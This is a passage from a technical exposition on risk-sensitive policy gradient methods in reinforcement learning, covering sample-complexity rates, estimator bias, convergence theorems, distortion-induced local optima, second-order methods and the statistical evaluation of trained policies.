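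At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constant factors, both schedules use 100 episodes per update. Vijayan and Prashanth's schedule takes 10,000 updates, or a million episodes in total, while the constant step takes 100 updates, or 10,000 episodes.

The constants matter a great deal too. Splitting the allowed error equally between the two terms minimises the total, which is then

$$\frac{8\,D\,L\,C}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

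In the sure-2 example, a policy that starts at $p=0.5$ has $D=0.6875$. The published formulas give $L=45$ and $C\approx26{,}800$, so the guarantee for $\varepsilon=0.1$ requires about 66 billion episodes. The true curvature is at most about 0.17, and the plug-in estimator's squared error is at most about $1.2/m$ for every $p$. With these values, the same theorem requires 47 updates of 240 episodes, or about 11,000 episodes in all. The formulas are useful for predicting how the number of episodes scales (halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 16), but not for choosing how many to run.

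### Small batches and the error they leave

Large batches are not always necessary, because noise partly averages out from one update to the next. Bias does not. Writing $\beta$ for a bound on the length of the bias and $\sigma^2/m$ for the variance, a slightly finer version of the argument bounds the average squared gradient by

$$\frac{2D}{N\eta}+\beta^2+\frac{L\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{m}.$$

A smaller step reduces the noise term without increasing $m$. OrderGrad's estimate is unbiased for its own objective, so the method can use a fixed batch size and take $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates with steps of order $\varepsilon^2$. The estimate from sorted returns has bias of order $1/m$ if the curvature of $g$ also changes at a bounded rate. Batches of order $1/\varepsilon$ then suffice, with steps of order $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ updates. Both methods use $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes in total,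 so the choice can depend on whether simulation or updating the network is the bottleneck.

If the batch is fixed and the estimate is biased, $\beta^2$ remains however long training continues. The sure-2 example shows what this can do. Averaged over batches, the one-batch estimate in episode form has the sign of

$$(m-1)(-2+2.5p)+1.$$

The true derivative changes sign at $p=0.8$, below which the policy should gamble less. The estimate changes sign at $0.8-0.4/(m-1)$, which is 0.796 with 100 episodes, 0.67 with four, and 0.4 with two. A policy that starts at $p=0.5$ and uses batches of two therefore drifts towards always gambling. Smaller steps make the drift smoother but don't change its direction. The plug-in formula avoids this error because its bias in this example only rescales the gradient.

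### Convergence in the limit

Lepel and Barakat also prove that, with probability 1, the distance between $\theta_k$ and the set of stationary points tends to zero as $k\to\infty$. They assume that the step sizes $\eta_k$ have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, as with $\eta_k=1/k$. They also assume that the batch size grows without limit, though possibly slowly, and that the parameters stay within a bounded region.

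The proof treats the step sizes as elapsed time. Late in training, any fixed stretch of this time contains a great many tiny updates. Their noise cancels out because the squared steps have a finite sum, and the bias vanishes because the batches grow. What remains is the differential equation

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\nabla J(\theta).$$

Along a solution of the differential equation, the objective $J$ rises at rate $\|\nabla J\|^2$, so it can stop rising only where the gradient is zero. The step sizes have to sum to infinity because otherwise the total elapsed time would be finite and the parameters would stop before reaching such a point. With a fixed batch, the estimator's bias is added to $\nabla J$ in the equation, and the parameters settle where the two cancel.

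The theorem guarantees that the parameters converge to the set of stationary points, but not that they settle at any one of them. For example, they may keep drifting along a ridge where the objective is constant.

Because the theorem requires bounded parameters, it does not cover some runs that approach the best policy. In the sure-2 problem, the best softmax policy never gambles, which would take $\theta=-\infty$, so a run that learns to stop gambling leaves every bounded region. The only stationary point at a finite $\theta$ is $p=0.8$, the worst policy. Lepel and Barakat suggest projecting the parameters back into a fixed region after each update. If that region is $[-5, 5]$, $\theta$ can settle at −5, where the policy gambles 0.7% of the time. The limit set then also has to include boundary points at which the gradient points outwards. The finite-time bound does not require bounded parameters.

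Decreasing steps also slow convergence, so a constant step is better for a run of finite length. With steps of order $k^{-c}$ for some $c$ between 1/2 and 1, the bound on the squared gradient after $N$ updates falls as $N^{-(1-c)}$. With $1/k$ steps it falls as $1/\log N$, so halving the bound reached after a thousand updates would take a million updates in total. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026), which trains policies on a loss computed from a whole distribution, has the same logarithm in its convergence theorem for $1/k$ steps. Its gradient estimate is also biased, and the hardest part of the proof was showing that the objective is smooth.

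### Putting published rates in one unit

To compare two rates, we need to know what $\varepsilon$ bounds and whether the rate counts updates or episodes. If a paper bounds the squared gradient norm by $\varepsilon$, its $\varepsilon$ corresponds to our $\varepsilon^2$, so every exponent of $\varepsilon$ doubles when we convert its rate to ours. If it counts updates, we must also multiply by the batch size to get the number of episodes.

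Pachal and colleagues compare sample complexities in a table that lists $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for REINFORCE, $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for a method called HAPG, and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for Vijayan and Prashanth's DRM algorithm. The last figure should be $\varepsilon^{-6}$, because it counts updates instead of episodes and refers to the squared norm, while Pachal and colleagues define stationarity through the norm itself. This correction makes Vijayan and Prashanth's algorithm the slowest in the table instead of the fastest. Without it, the table would imply that optimising a DRM takes far fewer episodes than optimising the mean. Pachal and colleagues' own algorithm, which uses second derivatives, has a listed rate of $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$, so it appears slower than the earlier DRM method in the table but is much faster after the correction.

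*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* requires $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples each, for a total of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, calculated in the same way as for the constant-step schedule. The guarantee applies while the algorithm's beliefs about the environment stay fixed.

### What the mean objective costs

For the ordinary mean, REINFORCE also takes order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes, so a smooth distortion changes the constants but not the exponent. Paczolay and colleagues prove the result for the mean by assuming a smooth objective, bounded rewards and scores with a bounded mean square. The proofs for distortions need the stronger assumption that the scores themselves are bounded.

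Variance reduction lowers the exponent to 3. It relies on the fact that the gradient changes little between one update and the next, so estimating the change takes fewer episodes than estimating the gradient afresh. Paczolay and colleagues' algorithm, DEF-PG, keeps a running estimate $v$ and updates it in one of two ways:

- Occasionally, it replaces $v$ with a fresh estimate from a batch of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes.
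- Otherwise, it runs a single episode, uses it to estimate the gradient at both the new and the old policy, and adds the difference to $v$.

Each update uses a large batch with probability one over that batch's size, so it needs about two episodes on average. The steps must be of order $\varepsilon$ to keep successive policies close, so the method takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ updates and a number of episodes of the same order. Ignoring constants, this means a thousand episodes instead of ten thousand at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

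Using one episode for two policies requires importance weights, whose variance can be infinite. With Gaussian policies, it is infinite when the standard deviation of the policy being evaluated is at least $\sqrt2$ times that of the policy that ran the episode. Most earlier proofs of the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate assumed that the variance is bounded. DEF-PG runs the episode with one of the two policies, chosen with equal probability, and divides by the average of the episode's probabilities under the two. No weight can then exceed 2, so the assumption is unnecessary. DEF-PG still requires bounded scores, which most Gaussian policies don't have.

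Paczolay and colleagues also prove that these exponents are the best possible in a model where the learner observes only rewards and scores, not states or actions, and where rewards may depend directly on the policy's parameters. In the worst case, any algorithm in this model needs order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes if it queries one policy at a time, and order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ if it can compare two policies using shared randomness. Whether the same limits apply to real learners, which observe their states and actions, is an open question.

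Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, reach a lower exponent by keeping every past episode and reweighting it for the current policy. Their algorithm, RT-PG, replaces each importance weight $\omega$ with

$$\frac1{(1-\lambda)/\omega+\lambda},$$

which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. The error of the gradient estimate then depends on the number of stored episodes instead of the latest batch. In norm units, the total is of order $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

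The factor $d$ arises because the current parameters were updated using the stored episodes, so those episodes are no longer independent evidence about the current policy. The proof therefore bounds the error at all nearby parameter values at once, and there are more of these to cover in higher dimensions. Ignoring constants, $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^{-4}$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$ only with fewer than 100 parameters. The factor $d$ also explains why RT-PG does not contradict the lower bound, whose hardest problems have a number of parameters that grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The proof also assumes that the importance weights have bounded variance, which the lower bound does not require.

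Reusing earlier batches can still reduce the number of episodes needed in practice. In ten runs of a pole-balancing task, the ordinary method needed about twice as many episodes as RT-PG using the last two batches, and 6.5 to 7.1 times as many as RT-PG using the last eight.

| Method | Objective | Published rate | What it measures | Episodes for gradient norm $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
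| REINFORCE | Mean | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Episodes, norm | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| DEF-PG (Paczolay and colleagues) | Mean | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | Episodes, norm | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| RT-PG (Montenegro and colleagues) | Mean | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | Episodes, squared norm | $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Likelihood ratio (Vijayan and Prashanth) | Smooth DRM | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Updates, squared norm | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |
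| Likelihood ratio, constant step (Lepel and Barakat) | CPT with smooth weights | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Episodes, norm | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Smoothed functional (Vijayan and Prashanth's later paper) | Smooth risk measures | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Updates, squared norm | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |

Rates for reaching the best policy do not belong in this table, because their $\varepsilon$ measures the shortfall in expected return, not the size of the gradient. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) proves that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best return takes at least order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes, even for problems with no suboptimal stationary points. A single algorithm can have different rates under the two criteria. Paczolay and colleagues mention one by Fatkhullin and colleagues that, under an extra condition on the policy class, comes within $\varepsilon$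 of the best return in $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ episodes but takes $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ to reduce the gradient norm to $\varepsilon$.

### Does variance reduction work for distortions?

No published proof appears to state an $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate to a first-order stationary point for a DRM or a CPT value. The estimates that Pachal and colleagues call "variance-reduced" use the rank-weighted shortcut described earlier and do not compare successive policies. For methods that use second derivatives, *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) improves the rate from $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, again for the mean.

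For polynomial distortions, however, the rate follows from existing theory. Paczolay and colleagues' general theorem applies when the objective is smooth, the gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance, and the difference between paired estimates shrinks with the distance between the two policies. A fixed-$k$ objective meets these conditions if we treat $k$ episodes as one long episode whose only reward, given at the end, is the weighted sum of the sorted returns. The expected return of this long episode equals the objective. For $g(s)=s^2$, the algorithm would run episodes in pairs, toss one coin per pair to choose the policy, and use the lower return as the reward for both.

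Some other distortions reduce to this case. The cautious exponential distortion is a weighted average of powers:

$$\frac{e^s-1}{e-1}=\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac{1}{k!\,(e-1)}\,s^k.$$

We can therefore draw the group size $k$ at random with these weights, run $k$ episodes and use the lowest return. The estimate is unbiased, and a group contains only 1.6 episodes on average.

For a general smooth $g$, the estimated slopes would slightly bias the difference that each single-episode update adds to the running estimate, and these errors could accumulate until the next large batch. A proof would have to show that the bias also shrinks when the two policies are close. Zhang and colleagues' TSIVR-PG, which Paczolay and colleagues discuss, may offer another route. It attains $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for softmax policies and objectives that depend nonlinearly on how often the policy visits each state and action.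 These frequencies do not normally determine the distribution of returns, but they do if the state includes the time and the accumulated reward.

### What the assumptions rule out

As noted earlier, Vijayan and Prashanth's inference of a maximum episode length fails. Proving convergence adds a further problem, because the constants must hold for all $\theta$ at once. Suppose an episode ends when the policy selects a particular action, which it does with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ at each step. The average episode length is then $1/\sigma(\theta)$, which is finite for every $\theta$ but grows without bound as $\theta$ decreases, so no single $H$ bounds even the average length for all $\theta$.

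A fixed time limit solves both problems. When the objective is the mean return, Paczolay and colleagues instead end the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step and leave the rewards undiscounted, which gives the same expected return as discounting. This equivalence does not hold for risk objectives. If every step gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted return is always 10, but the randomly stopped return has mean 10 and standard deviation 9.5, so a cautious DRM would penalise risk that the stopping rule created.

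The guarantees require many more episodes when episodes are long. Without discounting, $D$, $M$, $A$ and $B$ all grow in proportion to the episode length $H$. The total $8DLC/\varepsilon^4$ therefore grows as $H^8$, so doubling $H$ multiplies it by 256. This growth is partly an artefact of the proof. The scores of different steps are uncorrelated, so the typical norm of an episode's score grows as $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. Using this in the bounds lowers the growth to $H^6$, which matches Paczolay and colleagues' bound for the mean, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the episode length.

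Requiring bounded scores excludes Gaussian policies, the usual choice for continuous actions, because an action far from the mean can have an arbitrarily long score. The published theorems for DRMs and CPT values already assume finitely many actions. The requirement can probably be relaxed, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a bound on the average fourth power of the score's length is enough for an error of order $1/m$. A Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation and a mean that is linear in bounded features satisfies this weaker condition if episodes have a time limit.

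Softmax policies with linear features also have bounded second derivatives. Neural networks generally do not, because their curvature can grow with the weights, and ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere. For neural networks, $L$ can at best hold over the region of parameters that training reaches.

The bound on the curvature of $g$ excludes CVaR, VaR and the standard CPT weights. Trimming the ends of a CPT weight function restores the bound, but the guarantee can then require many episodes. Both the number of updates and the batch size depend on the curvature $K$, and for large $K$ the total number of episodes grows as $K^3$. For square-root weights, trimming a tenth as much raises $K$ by a factor of about 32 and the number of episodes the guarantee requires by a factor of about 32,000.

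Common implementations also differ from the algorithm that the theorems describe. They use Adam, clip large updates, and reuse each batch several times, while the proofs for sorted returns cover plain gradient steps and fresh episodes at every update. Vijayan and Prashanth's off-policy theorem gives the same rate in $N$ when a different policy collects the episodes, but it still assumes new episodes for each update, so it doesn't cover reused batches.

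## What a stationary policy is worth

A run can satisfy every assumption of the convergence theorems, reach a point where the gradient is almost zero, and still end with a poor policy. The theorems also guarantee only a stationary point when the objective is the mean return, but a risk-averse distortion can add poor local optima that the mean objective does not have.

### A local optimum that the distortion creates

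The earlier choice between a sure 2 and a gamble on 5 or 0 shows that gradient ascent can converge to the worse policy. Under $g(s)=s^2$, gambling with probability $p$ has value $2-2p+1.25p^2$, which is lowest at $p=0.8$. At $p=0.9$ the slope is $+0.25$, so ascent from there approaches always gambling, which has value 1.25, although never gambling has value 2. With a softmax policy, the gradient shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1, so the run counts as converged.

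The mean return is $2+0.5p$, which is linear in $p$ and has no such suboptimal local maximum. When $g$ is convex, a mixture of two policies is worth at most the average of their values, so the objective can be lower between them than at either one. Gradient ascent then moves toward the policy on the side where it starts. The gradient vanishes in the flat regions of CVaR, but here it is accurate and points away from the better policy, so larger batches do not help.

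The trap at $p=1$ exists for every smooth $g$ with a positive slope at 1/2, however cautious $g$ is. When the policy always gambles, half of the episodes exceed any given threshold between 0 and 5, so the slope of $g$ is $g'(1/2)$ at all these thresholds. The weight $\varphi$ is therefore proportional to the return, and the gradient points toward the option with the higher mean.

This matters for methods such as soft risk, which start by maximizing the mean and add risk aversion gradually. Suppose the objective is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the Gini deviation, and $\lambda$ rises slowly from 0 to 1. The policy first moves to $p\approx1$, where the slope with respect to $p$ is 0.5 for every $\lambda$, so it stays there. A random start does better in this example, because only about 8% of runs start above $p=0.8$ if the softmax parameter is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

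### Saddle points and second-order stationarity

Some stationary points are easier to escape. Consider a two-step episode with two actions at each step, which returns 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. The policy cannot see its first action when it takes the second. If it chooses each action half the time at both steps, changing the probabilities at one step alone does not affect the chance of a match, so the gradient is zero. This point is a saddle, because making the same action more likely at both steps raises the chance of a match, while favouring different actions lowers it. Under $g(s)=s^2$, the policy at the saddle is worth 0.25, while one that always matches is worth 1.

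The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, shows the difference. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and at this saddle they are $+1/8$ and $-1/8$ in softmax parameters. Exact gradient ascent started at the saddle would stay there. Sampling noise pushes the parameters away, and each update then multiplies their distance from the saddle along the rising direction by about $1+\eta/8$ for step size $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, that distance takes roughly 370 updates to grow from 0.01 to 1.

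At a second-order stationary point of a maximised objective, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no positive eigenvalues. Pachal and colleagues describe the Hessian there as positive semi-definite, which is the condition for minimisation, but their formal definition has the right sign. It requires the expected gradient norm to be at most $\varepsilon$ and the expected largest eigenvalue of the Hessian to be at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

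In the sure-2 example, this condition excludes $p=0.8$, the worst policy, because the curve bends upwards there, but it still allows the policy that always gambles, which is a local maximum.

### The policy Hessian and the cubic Newton step

Differentiating the gradient theorem once more with the product rule gives Pachal and colleagues' Hessian theorem for a distortion riskmetric:

$$\nabla^2\rho_h=\int_{-M}^{M}h''(1-F)\,\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top dx-\int_{-M}^{M}h'(1-F)\,\nabla^2F\,dx.$$

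The second integral is the curvature we would get by freezing the weights $\varphi$ and treating them as an ordinary reward. The first comes from the distortion. Since $\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, the first integral can only add upward curvature when $h$ is convex and only remove it when $h$ is concave. In the sure-2 example, if we differentiate with respect to $p$, $F$ is linear, so the second integral is zero. The first is $2\cdot\frac14\cdot5=2.5$, so all of the curvature that creates the trap comes from the distortion.

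The algorithm estimates the Hessian by replacing $F$, $\nabla F$ and $\nabla^2F$ with sample averages, as the plug-in gradient does. The mean squared error falls as $1/b$ with $b$ episodes. The proof needs a bounded third derivative of $h$ because the formula now contains $h''$, which has to change at a bounded rate.

This condition excludes some distortions that the first-order theory allows, such as $s^{2.5}$, whose third derivative is infinite at zero. The mean, the Gini deviation, the exponential distortion and $s^r$ with $r=2$ or $r\ge3$ satisfy the condition. Pachal and colleagues also mark the Wang transform as satisfying it, but its slope is infinite at one end.

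An ordinary Newton step moves to the stationary point of a quadratic approximation, whether that point is a maximum or not. From $p=0.9$ in the sure-2 example, it moves by $-0.25/2.5=-0.1$ and lands exactly on the worst policy. The cubic-regularised version instead chooses the change $\Delta$ that maximises

$$\hat g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top\hat H\Delta-\tfrac{\alpha}{6}\|\Delta\|^3,$$

where $\hat g$ and $\hat H$ are the estimated gradient and Hessian and $\alpha$ here is a penalty. The cubic term keeps the step finite when the curvature is positive. At $p=0.8$, where the gradient is zero, the step has length $5/\alpha$ and either direction is equally good, so chance decides whether the run ends at 2 or at 1.25. From $p=0.9$ the method moves towards the gamble, just as gradient ascent does.

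The theorem prescribes three quantities:

- the number of updates grows as $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$, because a step of length about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ raises the objective by about $\varepsilon^{1.5}$;
- each gradient estimate uses on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes;
- each Hessian estimate uses on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ episodes, since it can be less accurate when steps are short.

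The total is $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ episodes for the gradients and $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ for the Hessians. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, this means about 32 updates and 3,500 episodes, compared with 10,000 episodes for the first-order method with a constant step. The constants are less favourable, because the Hessian batch grows with the number of parameters $d$ at least as fast as $d^{2/3}$, while the first-order bounds depend on $d$ only logarithmically or not at all.

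The curvature guarantee is also weak at realistic values of $\varepsilon$. The curvature at $p=0.8$ with respect to the softmax parameter is only 0.064. With the published constants, the theorem rules out this policy only when $\varepsilon$ is about one millionth, and then the factor $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ alone exceeds $10^{20}$. The true constants are surely smaller, though one of the published constants is too small because the proof treats the probability of each episode as the same under both policies when it compares their Hessians. Restoring the missing terms changes that constant but not the exponent.

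### What the Newton experiments found

Pachal and colleagues tested the method on two risk-seeking objectives, the Gini deviation and the dual-power distortion $1-(1-s)^2$, with ten runs per setting and 200 episodes per update. All the experiments used the rank-weighted shortcut, which is not the gradient of either objective, so they do not test the theorem.

In the cliff-walk task, an agent crosses a grid of 4 by 12 cells. Each step incurs a penalty of 1, and falling off the cliff along the bottom edge incurs a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start. Training added a penalty for distance from the goal, but the results below leave that penalty out.

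| Method | Objective | Return, mean ± standard deviation | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Mean | −16.2 ± 0.5 | −22 | −16 |
| Cubic Newton | Mean | −16.0 ± 0.9 | −24 | −16 |
| REINFORCE with shortcut | Gini deviation | −14.1 ± 5.4 | −123 | −12 |
| Cubic Newton with shortcut | Gini deviation | −13.6 ± 4.9 | −123 | −12 |

The policies trained on the Gini deviation took the short path along the cliff and occasionally fell, while the risk-neutral ones went round the far edge of the grid. Moves in this grid are deterministic, so the only risk of falling comes from the policy's own randomness. A policy that always takes the short path returns −12 every time and is the best policy under the mean and under every DRM. The risk-neutral runs had therefore stopped at a policy about 4 points below their own optimum, and the difference in routes does not reflect a choice between risk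 and safety.

The Gini deviation does not explain the higher mean either. A guaranteed return of −12 has a Gini deviation of zero, the lowest possible value, and an agent that truly maximised this objective would fall off the cliff on purpose in some episodes.

Pachal and colleagues also scored the risk-neutral policy on the risk objectives in the humanoid task, which simulates a walking robot. On the dual-power DRM, the policy trained on that objective scored 126.0 and the risk-neutral policy scored 114.3. On the Gini deviation, the policy trained on it scored 13.5 and the risk-neutral policy scored 11.3.

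Since $1-(1-s)^2=s+(s-s^2)$, the dual-power value is the mean plus the Gini deviation. Of the 11.7 gain in this value, 11.4 came from the mean, which rose from 103.0 to 114.4, and only 0.3 came from greater spread. A better risk-neutral optimiser might also have found the increase in the mean.

The case for using second derivatives is modest. The Newton method learned faster than the first-order method early in humanoid training and reached the better cliff-walk policies more often, but it made no clear difference on cart pole, where the policy was linear. It needs about as much computation as a first-order method because the implementation stores the Hessian's products with vectors instead of the Hessian itself.

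### When a small gradient implies a near-optimal policy

Under some conditions, every stationary point of the mean return is globally optimal. This follows from gradient domination, which means that the gap between a policy's value and the best value is at most a constant times the fastest improvement available by shifting towards some other policy. Agarwal and colleagues proved this property in 2019 for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities. At a suboptimal policy, some state has an action that is better than the policy's average there, and making that action more likely raises the mean. The constant depends on how much more often the best policy visits each state than the current policy does, so the guarantee fails if the current policy never reaches an important state.

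Huang and colleagues ask whether coherent risk applied at every step has the same property. It does have a Bellman equation, but the imagined adversary who reweights the next states responds to the policy, so the equation is not linear in the action probabilities. They prove that

$$\text{shortfall}\le D\,\big(G+\epsilon_L+\epsilon_U\big),$$

where $D$ is the constant for state visits and $G$ is the fastest improvement available. The residual $\epsilon_L$ measures how much the adversary's multipliers differ between the current and the best policy, and $\epsilon_U$ measures how nonlinearly the limits on the adversary depend on the policy. Both are zero for the mean. For CVaR, $\epsilon_U$ is zero and the bound on $\epsilon_L$ grows as $1/\alpha$.

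Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the two sides are equal, so the residuals are not an artefact of the proof. The two sides are also equal in the sure-2 example. Under CVaR of the worst quarter, a policy with $p=0.9$ is worth 0, its gradient is zero, and its shortfall is 2. The multiplier for CVaR is the VaR, which is 0 for this policy and 2 for the best one, so $\epsilon_L$ is 2 and accounts for the entire shortfall.

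With exact gradients and a smooth objective, the first part of the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates, but the residuals remain. Huang and colleagues tested a policy on the cliff walk with CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ applied at each step, and it took a longer path even when all moves were deterministic. They note that the shortest path is optimal at every $\alpha$ in that deterministic case.

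Yu and Ying (2023), in *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, obtain a true global guarantee by choosing a different objective. Their expected conditional risk measure takes the cost of each period, computes a mixture of its mean and CVaR given what was known one period earlier, and adds up the expected values of these risks. Nothing is nested. The Rockafellar–Uryasev form turns each CVaR into an ordinary expectation with a threshold $k_t$, which the agent chooses one step in advance as an extra action and then carries as part of the state. From the second step on, the cost becomes

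$$(1-\lambda)C_t+\frac\lambda\alpha(C_t-k_t)^++\gamma\lambda k_{t+1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on CVaR. Minimising the expected total of these costs is a risk-neutral problem, apart from a different cost at the first step, so the global theory for the mean carries over with small changes.

The algorithm is a natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient so that step size measures change in the policy instead of in its parameters. It adds a small bonus for randomness to the objective. With a table of softmax parameters and exact evaluation of each policy, the error for this modified objective shrinks by a constant factor per update. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the original objective takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ updates at a fixed learning rate.

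The theory requires a finite grid of thresholds. If each cost is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, total costs can reach 100. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the grid then needs about 1,040 levels for the bound to guarantee a loss below 1. Yu and Ying point out that the number of updates barely depends on the grid. However, each update covers every combination of old and new threshold, about a million for each state and action.

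A more serious limitation is that the objective only accounts for uncertainty that lasts until the period of payment. The gamble on 5 or 0 shows this, with $\lambda=1$, CVaR of the worst half and no discounting. If the agent learns the outcome and receives the payment in the same step, the gamble is worth 0 and the sure 2 is better. If it learns the outcome one step before the payment, no uncertainty remains when the risk is computed, so the gamble is worth its mean of 2.5 and is better than the sure 2. A user who cares about the total would regard the two cases as identical.

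### Does the risk of the whole return have such a structure?

*Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) studies objectives that depend on the occupancy measure, which records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state and action. The mean return is one such objective and is linear in the occupancy measure. Others are exploration, which maximises the entropy of the visited states, and imitation, which keeps the occupancy close to an expert's.

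If the objective is concave in the occupancy measure, it has no suboptimal local maxima under suitable conditions. A mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, so moving a small share $\eta$ of the way from the current occupancy measure to the best one gives a valid policy. By concavity, this move closes at least a share $\eta$ of the gap in value. If small changes in the parameters can produce the new policy, the gradient cannot vanish until the gap is zero.

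Under these conditions, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best value requires on the order of $m\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, where $m$ is the number of parameters in the model that estimates the occupancy. Without concavity, Barakat and colleagues prove only convergence to a first-order stationary point.

The condition on the parameters is strict. Small changes in the parameters must match small changes in the occupancy one-to-one, and the change in the parameters must be at most a fixed multiple of the change in the occupancy. A softmax policy fails this condition if its parameters can grow without bound, because changing $p$ by the same amount takes an ever larger change in $\theta$ as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A neural network that shares weights between states generally fails it too.

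The risk of the whole return fits this framework if the state includes the time and the accumulated reward, which Lepel and Barakat show are sufficient inputs for an optimal policy. Each survival probability is then linear in the occupancy, and a DRM applies $g$ to it. So the DRM is concave in the occupancy exactly when $g$ is concave, and for returns a concave $g$ is risk-seeking.

In the sure-2 example, $g(s)=1-(1-s)^2$ gives $2+3p-1.25p^2$, which rises up to $p=1$ and has no trap. A cautious DRM is convex in the occupancy, and a convex function is hard to maximise because every corner of the feasible region may be a local maximum. The global guarantee therefore covers risk-seeking distortions but not cautious ones, for which only the first-order result holds. CPT weights are typically concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones, so the argument does not cover them either.

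For CVaR, we can avoid this problem by fixing the threshold $k$. The Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is then an ordinary expectation, so it is linear in the occupancy and the theory for the mean applies. We can train one policy for each $k$ on a grid and keep the one with the highest value. If the threshold is too low by $\delta$, the loss is at most $\delta$, so a grid with spacing $\delta$ loses at most $\delta$.

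In the sure-2 example with $\alpha=0.25$, the objective at $k=2$ is $2-4p$, which has no flat region, so training reaches the best policy from any start. At $k=0$ the objective is zero everywhere, and at $k=5$ it is highest for the gamble but never exceeds −5, so the comparison correctly selects $k=2$. Each threshold requires a full training run, which still has to visit the relevant states. Other cautious distortions combine CVaRs at many levels and would need a threshold for each, which quickly becomes impractical.

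### Judging a finished run

Most users have no global guarantee, so they have to compare several runs. The number they need depends on how much of the parameter space leads to a poor policy. Huang and colleagues describe a choice between two arms. The first has a cost of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the second always has a cost of 0.5. At $\alpha=0.1$, every policy that picks the first arm with probability at least 1/8 has the same CVaR and a zero gradient. If the initial probability of picking the first arm is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, users need 23 starts for a 95% chance that at least one begins outside this region.

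Changing only the random seed may not vary the starting policy enough, because newly initialised networks often give all actions nearly equal probability. I would include at least one run that starts from a risk-neutral policy and one that starts from a cautious policy, such as one trained with a much stronger distortion. In the sure-2 example under $s^2$, the first run ends at 1.25 and the second at 2, which shows that the first is stuck at a worse policy.

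Comparing the policies requires episodes that were not used in training, and estimating the value of the selected policy requires another fresh set. If ten policies are equally good and we report the highest of their ten estimates, that estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

We should also score each run separately before averaging, because pooling the returns changes the objective. If half the runs end with the sure 2 and half with the gamble, the average of their values under $s^2$ is 1.625. Pooling their returns instead gives 1.3125, the value of a single policy that gambles half the time.

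The standard error of a DRM estimated from a large sample of $m$ episodes is the standard deviation of $\varphi(R)$ divided by $\sqrt m$, because the weight $\varphi$ is the marginal value of an episode. For CVaR, this equals the standard deviation of the shortfall $(q-R)^+$ divided by $\alpha\sqrt m$. If returns are normal, estimating CVaR to the same precision as the mean takes about 6 times as many episodes at $\alpha=0.05$ and about 21 times as many at $\alpha=0.01$. If their standard deviation is 20, a 95% interval of ±2 takes about 2,300 episodes for the 5% CVaR and 400 for the mean.

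This interval is unreliable when disasters are rare enough for the test episodes to miss, because resampling the same episodes cannot reveal them. If 1,000 episodes contain no disaster, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is still about 0.3%. For example, if a cliff-walk policy returned −12 in all 1,000 episodes, its estimated 5% CVaR would be −12. If it actually falls 0.3% of the time and then returns −123, its true 5% CVaR is about −18.7.

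A safer lower limit uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for any distribution. It moves a share $t=\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ of the probability from the best sampled returns to the lowest possible return and recomputes the DRM. The true value lies above the result with probability at least $1-\delta$, but the interval is very wide for small $\alpha$. With 2,300 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, $t$ is about 2.6%, so the lowest possible return makes up about half of the worst 5%. I would report both limits when a single disaster matters, and state how many test episodes fell in the tail.

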